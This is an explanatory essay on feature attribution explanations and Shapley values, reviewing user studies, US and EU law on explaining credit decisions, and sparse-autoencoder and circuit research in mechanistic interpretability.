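Lundberg and Lee's experiments suggested that people find the Shapley division natural, but they may still be unable to use it. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether people could use it.

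One study recruited 796 people through an online labour market and showed them explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on New York listings, and the other was less accurate because it was trained on Los Angeles listings. Participants had to pick the more accurate model. Each group saw either SHAP attributions, importance scores from one of two kinds of linear regression, or random numbers as a placebo, all in the same bar chart format.

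| Explanation | Correct, basic features | Correct, with eight extra features | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The placebo group scored 60.2% even though they had no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they saw, which gave the right answer in 6 of the 10 examples. SHAP improved on the placebo by about 9 percentage points with the extra features and 3 without them.

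A linear regression is a sum, so an additive explanation of it leaves out no interactions. Yet in the regression task, these explanations did no better overall than random numbers, so additivity's failure to represent interactions was not what held people back. They may have had too little information, because a bar chart of important features doesn't show how well a model will predict prices in another city.

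### Loan decisions and fraud reviews

Helping someone decide a case is closer to what banks want from explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people, most with little experience of lending, accept or reject eight loan applications. One group decided without the model's help. Another saw the model's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all this plus one type of explanation each: a SHAP bar chart, three similar applications, a rule, or three counterfactuals. The model was wrong about three of the eight loans.

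Cau and Spano expected the SHAP group to be the most accurate, but the results did not support this. The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with SHAP as with no AI (p = 0.035), and about 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals as with no AI (p = 0.015). Neither result met the stricter threshold of 0.01 they had set to account for testing several hypotheses. Even a clear gain over no AI would not have shown that the shares caused it, since the AI's recommendation alone might have done so.

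Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP charts. But in an exploratory analysis, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the model was wrong, and made almost no difference when it was right. If this result holds up, the counterfactuals were better than the SHAP charts for catching the model's errors.

Professionals might benefit more from attributions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, over 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, two of them on credit and one of real transactions. The analysts saw some cases with no explanation and others with one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing features. Every explanation had the same layout, with a bar chart and short written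 reasons.

The table gives odds ratios for six of the eight versions. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with having no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| How missing features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Independent replacement | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
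| Independent replacement, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Correlated replacement | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

No version reliably made the analysts more accurate, but some made them more confident. With correlated replacement, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence rose by 58%. The strongest predictor of an analyst's mistake was an error in the model's score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically.

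The study does not rule out a moderate benefit, because the best odds ratio for accuracy, 1.19, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. It also doesn't show that additivity inflates users' confidence. All eight versions satisfy completeness, but their effects on confidence ranged from almost nothing to the 58% increase.

The same data offer the kind of test Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted for formal measures of quality. Higher scores on standard measures, such as faithfulness to the model, were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Attributions concentrated on fewer features, which researchers often assume are easier to read, were associated with lower confidence.

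### Results that favour attributions

The best evidence that additive explanations help people comes from a different task, predicting what the model will do. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud as they guessed a model's classifications from five features. Students who saw signed attributions, with bars pointing towards one class or the other, all settled on roughly adding up the bars and choosing the side with the larger total.

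The researchers then tested 335 people online. One group saw signed attributions, another saw only the bars that supported the model's classification, and a third saw no explanation. While the explanations were in view, people with signed attributions predicted the model's output significantly better than people with no explanation and marginally better than people with only supporting bars, although which differences were significant varied across three datasets. About 14% of participants seemed to answer at random. Among the rest, a model of their reasoning matched everyone who had signed attributions in view to the adding method. People with only supporting bars used a mixture of methods, and a few of them mistakenly learned patterns in the bar lengths while ignoring the feature values.

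This supports the defenders' claim that a sum is easy to read, since the students worked out how to use it without instruction. Without the opposing bars, the remaining bars no longer add up to the total, so comparing explanations with and without them is close to a test of completeness. But removing them also hides which features count against the classification, and people may have missed that information rather than the complete sum.

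The task also suits additivity unusually well, because someone who can add up the bars to get the score hardly needs to understand the model. Our applicant could not use the same skill to learn whether fixing one problem would get her the loan, which is closer to the questions covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. More impressively, people who had practised with explanations still predicted better than the third group after the explanations were removed. But this was true of both kinds of bars, so it is not an argument for shares that sum. The researchers had also excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results apply to readers who already understood the display.

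Clinicians also rate attributions highly. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. The clinicians saw an attribution from Integrated Gradients, a counterfactual and a rule for each patient, and rated each explanation from −2 to +2. Attributions scored 0.17 points higher than counterfactuals for increasing trust in the model, 0.18 higher for understanding the model and 0.23 higher for being understandable themselves. They also led clinicians to make more changes to their ranking of the patient's most important signs.

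These differences are small, and those for trust and understanding were no longer significant when Brown and colleagues asked about each type in general at the end of the study. The study also did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and a clinician who changes a ranking after seeing an attribution may be correcting an error or introducing one.

The clinicians' preference isn't evidence for completeness either. The model used 55 features, but the display showed scores for only five to seven, converted into standard deviations, so the displayed scores didn't add up to the patient's risk. Of the 39 clinicians, 30 said they preferred to see only the most important features. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most cardiovascular clinicians agreed that SHAP gives an excellent quick overview, but wanted counterfactuals available when a prediction seemed uncertain.

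### Separating the form from its presentation

Together, the studies show that people can use additive explanations to work out a model's output, but not that people make better decisions with an attribution than with the model's prediction alone. The critics are right that people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. It is harder to establish whether additivity is to blame, because most of the studies compare additive explanations with one another or with alternatives that also differ in visual presentation.

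One study comes close to testing the additive form itself. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained a cancer risk calculator to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. They compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, the rule from the earlier penalty example that removes each feature in turn and breaks completeness. For one imaginary patient with a risk of 31.9%, the six Occlusion-1 figures added up to about 108 points, including 30.8 for difficulty swallowing and 28.7 for age.

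Everyone saw a SHAP chart. Half of each sample compared it with an Occlusion-1 chart, and the other half with Occlusion-1 in sentences. Members of the public rated their own understanding, from 0 to 10, at 5.6 for the SHAP chart, 5.5 for the Occlusion-1 chart and 6.6 for the sentences. Giving up completeness therefore made little difference to how well the public felt they understood a chart, but replacing the chart with sentences did improve their ratings. The medical students said they understood both forms of Occlusion-1 somewhat better than SHAP, but the difference was significant only for the sentences. They also trusted the Occlusion-1 chart 0.57 points more than the SHAP chart, which is some evidence that an explanation's content matters as well as its format.

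Participants scored poorly on understanding both methods. They had to choose the correct description of the percentages from four options, and their estimated success rates ranged from 24% to 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. The test may be unfair to SHAP because it counted "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature" as wrong. SHAP divides the difference between the patient's risk and a healthy person's among the features, so that answer is nearly right when the healthy person's risk is close to zero.

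Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP explanations written as sentences because they could not find a wording that was both faithful and easy to follow. As a result, the study can't separate the effect of sentences from the effect of Occlusion-1. The accounting interpretation of completeness suggests a wording: "Difficulty swallowing accounts for this much of the difference between your risk and a healthy person's."

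Training may also matter. Kaur and colleagues gave their participants written tutorials, and few could describe the charts afterwards. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave theirs ten practice cases with feedback, and the participants used the bars well. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the better result to practice, but an experiment on the additive form would have to control for training.

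The three banks from earlier would make a suitable experiment. Every participant would see applicants who have both a late payment and a high debt ratio. Two groups would also see a number for each problem, in the same layout. For one group, the numbers would be complete shares, and for the other, each would be the fall in the score if that problem alone went away. A third group would see only the score. Within each group, some people would get charts and others sentences, and some would practise with feedback beforehand. The researchers would then ask participants what would happen to the score if the applicant fixed one problem, and how sure they were of their answer.

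Part of the result is known in advance. The shares are one half at all three banks, but the right answer differs at each, so if the banks appear equally often, people who see shares can be right only a third of the time. Nobody knows whether they would realise this. A well-calibrated reader would admit to guessing, whereas the critics would expect a confident answer that the score falls by half. The other numbers could also mislead. At the OR bank, where fixing one problem changes nothing, a reader would see two zeros and might conclude that neither problem matters.

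If readers remained overconfident whether the shares were presented as charts or sentences, and even after practice, the additive form would be the likely cause. If practice removed the overconfidence, a bank could keep using shares with its own staff and train them properly, but it could hardly train an applicant who receives a single letter.

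## Who decides what counts as an explanation

An experiment with the three banks would measure how well people can predict the effect of fixing one problem, but not whether a refusal letter should help them predict it. Several groups have a claim to decide that. Developers know what their methods can calculate. The bank pays for the letters and answers for mistakes in them. The applicant bears the consequences of the refusal and knows things about her finances that her file leaves out. Courts and regulators can compel the others to comply.

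In practice, developers have mostly decided what counts as an explanation. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) observes that papers on explanation methods often name no intended user, and that the methods then tend to suit the people who built them. It cites interviews by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, who found that many organisations want to give users insight into their models, but that only the organisations' own developers use the explanations.

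### Starting from the people affected

Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that people with little power over a model should have more say in what counts as an explanation. They think this is particularly important when the model allocates resources such as health care or housing, because its developers are unlikely to share the experiences of the people it affects. They draw on the design researcher Shaowen Bardzell, who argued that one person's knowledge cannot replace another's. Designers who keep talking to users can therefore learn things that a scientific study would miss.

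Hancox-Li and Kumar propose that researchers study people's needs before designing a method, and test explanations on groups that algorithms have disadvantaged. Many studies instead recruit workers online and tell them little about why anyone wants the predictions. Users might even help design the methods. The nearest existing example they give is Gamut, an interactive tool for exploring generalised additive models. Its test users wanted to try it on their own data. Since those models are sums of curves, giving users more control doesn't require giving up additivity.

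Other proposals would change the charts themselves. In "seamful" design, designers deliberately expose the joins in a technology so that users keep more than one interpretation in mind. An attribution chart could remind viewers that features with separate bars may interact, or show the bars for strongly correlated features as less certain. At the AND bank, a bracket joining the two bars might prompt the applicant to ask whether the problems count only together.

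Hancox-Li and Kumar concede that participation is "not a cure-all". For example, a bank could choose the method, the baseline and the features, and then invite applicants to comment on the colours of a chart. A fair test of such an exercise is whether the participants could have changed any of the bank's earlier choices.

Participants may also disagree. One refused applicant wants to know how to get the loan next time, while another wants evidence of discrimination. An existing borrower may prefer the bank to reveal little, fearing that applicants will manipulate their scores and that the resulting bad loans will raise everyone's interest rate. Inviting all three does not determine whose wishes should count most.

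People can also prefer a false explanation. When Kaur and colleagues made their charts false by rearranging the feature names, data scientists remained just as confident in the explanations. A panel of applicants might have approved the same charts. This is a good reason to let participants decide which questions an explanation must answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

### Two maps of the people involved

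Weighing these interests requires first identifying them. Earlier frameworks sorted people by expertise or by role, such as "builder" or "consumer". Suresh and colleagues object that such labels combine what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient might both be "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they need different explanations.

Their own framework describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theories learned through study), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. The refused applicant may know no machine learning, but her personal knowledge of her debts could help her spot an error the developers missed.

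Suresh and colleagues divide needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it. The second has seven objectives, which include improving the model, complying with regulations, justifying a decision to someone else and contesting a decision. The third consists of the specific tasks through which people pursue these objectives, and one task can serve several objectives. The person refused may want to contest a decision, and so may lawyers, judges and activists.

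An additive attribution performs one of the five tasks that Suresh and colleagues list, understanding how different factors influence the output. They connect that task with learning about a subject and with checking whether a model obeys rules about which features it may use. They connect contesting a decision with two other tasks, judging whether the particular prediction is reliable and detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour. The tasks overlap, because a large share attributed to a suspicious feature can be a clue to discrimination, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal would usually need more than the shares.

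They also argue that an explanation of a loan decision is incomplete if it leaves out the social background to the data, such as redlining (denying credit to particular neighbourhoods) or the difficulty former prisoners have in finding work. This background could help an applicant argue that a feature is unfair. But a method that examines only the model cannot supply it, and a bank could not fit much of it into a letter.

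Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, is more concerned with whether people should accept an explanation. The example is Nora, a competent job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Kasirzadeh lists six kinds of information that might help explain the rejection. Three concern Nora's features: which ones correlate with the output, which ones cause it or would have changed it had they been different, and how she compares with similar applicants. The other three concern the system's design: its mathematics and what it optimises, the choice of features to represent her, and the data it learned from.

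Feature attributions belong to the first of these six kinds. They explain a score but not the choice of what it measures. Suppose the company defined a good employee as one who is unlikely to quit. This choice may have done more to exclude Nora than anything in her CV, but it would not appear among the shares. Kasirzadeh cites a real case in which a health-care system used predicted costs to measure how much patients would benefit from extra care, with harmful results for Black patients. Shares of a predicted cost could add up exactly without revealing this problem.

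Kasirzadeh's framework connects such reasons with social and ethical values and with a broad set of stakeholders. These stakeholders, who include policy-makers and social scientists, can use explanations to challenge a system's assumptions. The framework doesn't always require all six kinds, and an app that sorts dog photographs by breed may need few of them.

One of Kasirzadeh's conclusions goes too far. Kasirzadeh holds that if the algorithm rejected Nora partly because she is a woman, saying so is not a good explanation, even if it is true and Nora understands it, because gender should not have counted. Gender is a bad reason to reject her, but citing it is an excellent explanation of what the algorithm did, and her lawyer would need to know it. If an explanation had to give acceptable reasons, a company would have an excuse to leave out its worst ones.

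Both frameworks help designers notice people and needs they would otherwise overlook, but neither provides a rule for what to do when those needs conflict. For example, a better description of the applicant's needs will not help her if the bank already knows what she needs and prefers not to provide it.

### When the bank can choose its explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues concluded in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc explanations are poorly suited to holding a company to account. A developer debugging a model wants an informative explanation. But in a dispute over a refused loan, the bank produces the explanation and may benefit if it is uninformative or flattering. The facts about the model don't single out one correct explanation, and the bank controls the choices that remain.

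A bank can take advantage of this without lying. Suppose it adds up points for the age of an applicant's accounts and for her debt ratio, and lends to anyone with at least 50. An applicant gets 30 and asks why the bank refused her.

| | Account age | Debt ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Average for all applicants | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Average for applicants who just passed | 15 | 35 | 50 |
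| Difference from all applicants | −12 | −8 | −20 |
| Difference from applicants who just passed | −5 | −15 | −20 |

The last two rows both give Shapley values that add up to the 20 points she was short. The model is a plain sum, so there are no interactions to hide. Yet the main reason she fell short is the age of her accounts in the first of these rows and her debt ratio in the last. Young people and recent immigrants often have short credit histories, so a bank that expects complaints about how it treats them has a motive to use the last row.

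Requiring the bank to fix its baseline in advance would stop it from picking a different one for each applicant, but the bank could still choose the baseline that produced the fewest awkward letters overall. It also chooses the features and the attribution method. Removing this discretion requires someone outside the bank to set the rules.

### American credit law: the principal reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

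The commentary also describes how a lender that uses a scoring system may select the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The table shows both comparisons. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results.

An additive attribution would therefore satisfy the rule for a scorecard if the lender named the factors with the largest shortfalls. The rule doesn't require completeness, because the lender doesn't have to give any numbers, let alone numbers that add up. The rule is harder to apply to a model with interactions, where no factor has points of its own to compare with an average. Shapley values are one way to create such points, but it is debatable whether the results are "substantially similar".

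The American standard concerns the truth of the reasons more than their usefulness. A lender must give all the actual principal reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how one relates to creditworthiness, such as the age of her car in the commentary's example. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The AND bank and the OR bank could both comply by sending the same letter, naming a late payment and a high debt ratio, and neither applicant would learn whether fixing one problem was enough.

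### European law: a decision one can contest

European data protection law requires more of an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing.

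In 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not explain the result. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the account.

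The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of a calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

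The Court reached this standard partly by comparing translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch version uses a word meaning "useful" and the Romanian one a word meaning "relevant", while the Spanish and Polish versions stress the importance of the information. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They also relied on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, since nobody can do this properly without understanding the reasons. Hancox-Li and Kumar warned in 2021 that explanations designed to satisfy laws like the GDPR might not be the most helpful to the people affected. The judgment reduces that risk because its legal test includes what the person can do with an explanation.

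The judges did not discuss feature attributions, so how a court would treat them is a matter of inference. A list of shares identifies the data that counted and is much easier to read than a formula. But the Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how the result varies with the data, and the shares at the three banks leave this out. A letter stating that two problems each account for half of a score comes close to the "equal weighting" that the Austrian court found inadequate. A bank would be safer if it also reported the score with each problem removed, though the Court gave this kind of information as one acceptable answer, and a national court might accept others.

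Intelligible explanations are also hard to check. CK might not understand the formula, but without it nobody could confirm that the agency's account was true. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the account was false, and added that the right would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information. The Court of Justice replied that the agency would have to explain any difference between the score it had sent her and the profile behind the refusal. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

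This arrangement suits two readers who know different things, because the applicant gets a short account and an authority can get the means to test it. It would expose a false explanation like the one CK seems to have received, but it would work less well against the bank in the table, because both of the bank's explanations are true.

### The AI Act and its uncertain start

The GDPR right covers decisions made entirely by machine, so it does not apply when a loan officer looks at a score and then refuses the loan. The EU's AI Act covers such cases. The current text of *Article 86*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system. The right applies if they consider that a decision based on the system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the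 decision has legal or similarly significant effects. National Law Review (2026) lists credit assessment as a high-risk use.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where no other EU law already provides it. An AlgoSoc opinion piece published shortly before the Act's adoption questioned what the new right would add if the GDPR already contained one, but argued that it could still be useful. It seems most likely to be useful for decisions in which a person takes part.

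The explanation has to cover the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If the loan officer simply followed the score, a list of the largest shares might describe the main elements. But no attribution method can describe the system's role, because that depends on what happened at the bank, such as whether the officer was free to override the score and whether they looked at anything else.

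The article does not define "clear and meaningful". BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, insists that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The article does not state that condition, but courts may adopt it because the Court of Justice reads the GDPR in much the same way. On BEUC's reading, shares alone would often fall short, for the same reason as under the GDPR. Technical standards are unlikely to settle the matter soon, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports delays in developing European standards for the Act.

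It is also unclear when people can start to use the right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone Article 86. But that summer it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for credit assessment. Until then, a bank can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), supports the bank's argument. For high-risk systems already in service when the classification rules start, the Act will apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Under this wording, a refused applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and a private bank that keeps its old model largely unchanged may avoid the duty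 for longer. If the refusal was fully automated, the applicant can already demand an explanation under the GDPR.

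## Whether other formal ideals have the same effect

Hancox-Li and Kumar wrote about additivity, but their reasoning seems to apply to any convenient ideal, since researchers who start from what is tractable may lose sight of other meanings. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain large neural networks by their internal parts, is a good test. Much of its recent work starts from two ideals that concern a model's internal state, whereas additivity concerns its output.

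### Directions and sparsity

As a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. We can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and call it the model's state at that layer. Most of the numbers respond to many unrelated things rather than each standing for one concept.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The state is then the sum of the directions for the concepts that are present, each multiplied by its strength:

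x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here x is the state, each a is a direction and each z is a strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose state might combine directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Despite its name, the hypothesis has little to do with the linearity axiom, which concerns attributions for sums of models.

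The other ideal is sparsity, which means that only a few concepts are active at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. A network can then store far more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. With more directions than dimensions, the same state can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Requiring few non-zero strengths can narrow these down to one, much as Shapley's axioms narrow the possible attributions to one.

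Researchers look for the directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that they train to rebuild a model's states from a few active parts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training cost as the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt state. The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the price of using more parts. Other versions fix the number of active parts directly. The field often calls these parts "features", although they are not inputs like income. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call them latents, to distinguish what the autoencoder finds from the concepts in the model.

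### How the number of active parts shapes the result

Suppose a model's state has only two dimensions, one for "doctor" and one for "hospital". Half of all texts contain both concepts and produce the state (1, 1). A quarter contain only "doctor" and produce (1, 0), and a quarter contain only "hospital" and produce (0, 1). An autoencoder has two latents, whose strengths can't be negative. The latents could point in the directions of the two concepts, or one could point toward "doctor" and the other halfway between the two concepts. The table gives the average squared error for each choice.

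| Latents | One active per text | Up to two active per text |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" and "hospital" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Doctor" and the blend | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If only one latent can be active, the concepts' own directions miss half of the state (1, 1), which gives an error of 1 in half the texts. The blend rebuilds (1, 1) exactly. It fails only on texts with "hospital" alone, where the closest it can get is (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.5 in a quarter of the texts. The blend therefore has the lower average error, and a researcher who inspected the result would find no latent for hospitals. For the same model, allowing two active latents reverses the ranking. If the autoencoder had three latents, still with one active at a time, it could reduce the error to zero by giving the combination its own latent.

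Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with artificial data containing 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only 5 active latents, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73 and its latents were blends of concepts. An autoencoder built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by their error at a given level of sparsity, which here would lead them to discard the correct one. With 11 active latents, training recovered the true directions, and with 18 it produced some blends again. They warn that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together.

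They conclude that there is a correct number of active latents and that most autoencoders in use allow too few. They estimate this number by finding where the latents' directions overlap least. In Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, the estimate matched the number at which small sets of latents best identified known concepts. But because the method assumes that the concepts are nearly perpendicular directions, it helps researchers apply the two ideals well without testing whether they hold.

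### How precise an explanation has to be

Anyone explaining a network also has to decide how much error is acceptable and how to measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that both decisions depend on what the interpreter wants to do. A maximally precise explanation would reproduce the network's noise along with everything useful. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system will want much more detail than someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build on Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. Prompted by Nora Belrose, they add that people also need a measure of precision, and that choosing one involves value judgments.

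Korznikov and colleagues do not discuss values, but their experiment illustrates why the measure matters. They generated artificial states from 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others, and trained four leading designs of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the states, but three recovered only 7–9% of the concepts and the best recovered 43%. The recovered concepts were almost all among the most common, because rare concepts have little effect on average error. This measure may suit a researcher who wants a general picture of a model, but a safety auditor may be looking for something rare, such as signs of deception.

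Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat assumptions about the network as a separate matter. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that concepts are sparse and linear. Some designs add the assumption that a concept is rarely both weakly active and important. No method can separate a network's concepts without assuming something about their structure. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the interpreter's aims determine how well an explanation must fit the network but not whether it fits. This is close to the indirect role that Douglas gives to values in science.

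### The "Michael Jordan" group

Once an autoencoder has produced latents, people have to interpret them. The "Michael Jordan" label that Morreale and colleagues criticise comes from 2025 work by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, who traced how a language model arrives at its outputs. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute, drew a graph of how its latents influence one another, and kept only the parts that contributed most. They then grouped latents that seemed related. Besides the latents that respond to air conditioners, the "Michael Jordan" group has some that respond more strongly to Indiana Jones and Michael Jackson than to the basketball player. Morreale and colleagues call such groups approximations of approximations, because people are simplifying what is already a simplified copy of the model.

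The example is good evidence that people decide what a group of latents is about, but weaker evidence that this label is wrong, because a group can identify something that none of its members identifies alone. If one latent responds to people called Michael and another to basketball, both will be strongly active at the same time mainly when the text is about Jordan or another Michael who plays basketball. To test the label, researchers could check what activates the whole group and whether suppressing the group changes the model's answers about Jordan, since examples of what activates single latents don't settle either point.

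Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged these limits. As quoted by Morreale and colleagues, they called their labels imperfect and said they could not guarantee that the substitute had learned the same mechanisms as the original. The risk is greater for readers who see only the finished graph with its neat labels, much as the loan applicant sees only her shares.

### Concepts that are not directions

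*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. It lists several counterexamples to the strong version, including that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle and some represent the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. A single direction can't capture a circle, because moving along a line never returns you to where you started.

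Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how researchers define it. In work that the survey describes, Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to read the positions of the stones from the states of a model trained on games of Othello. A linear test for whether stones were black or white was right only 62–75% of the time, but a linear test for whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was reached 99%. Researchers who stopped after the first test might have wrongly concluded that the representation was non-linear.

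In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width. This requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. As the count rises, the model's state moves along a twisting curve that occupies about six dimensions, rather than in a single direction, even though a linear formula predicts the count almost perfectly from the state (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers replaced the part of the state in these dimensions with its average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line.

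They could also describe the count with ten latents, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Both descriptions fit the states closely. Gurnee and colleagues found the latents useful for orienting themselves, and the curve better for understanding how the model compares the count with the width of the line. They call the many small pieces that latents produce a "complexity tax". The curve avoids this fragmentation, but finding one takes researchers a lot of time and is much harder when nobody knows which quantity to look for.

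*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders tend to break such curves into overlapping fragments, so single latents rarely reveal them. This may explain why autoencoders trained on the same model often find different latents, since they can divide one curve in several equally valid ways. It may also explain why changing a single latent often fails to steer a model, since the change can push the state off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues propose that future methods treat whole shapes, as well as directions, as basic units.

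Sparsity loses less information here than additivity did when it gave the AND bank and the OR bank the same shares. If an autoencoder rebuilds the states well, its latents together still contain the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves by looking for latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. Gurnee and colleagues suspected a curve only after noticing families of related latents. This counts against the claim that a formal ideal makes a field stop looking for other meanings, because here sparsity helped researchers find something it describes badly.

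### Rival circuits

Researchers in this field also look for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and often assume that each behaviour has one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this assumption on small networks that compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Even strict causal tests did not single out one explanation.

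It matters whether such rivals differ in what they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs but kept the task the same, in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different structures but were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things.

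An analyst's choice between circuits is fairly harmless if the circuits are interchangeable, but if they do different things, the choice affects what a reader will believe about the model. *Explanation Multiplicity* is about explanations that companies file with regulators. A company that can choose among several defensible circuits is in much the same position as the bank that can choose its baseline.

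### How well sparse methods perform

If sparsity reveals the concepts a model uses, it should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They expected a detector that used only a few latents to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

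The results were the opposite. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses one direction in the whole state, was almost perfect even on new jailbreaks. A single latent could not fit the training examples, and the roughly 20 latents that could did clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

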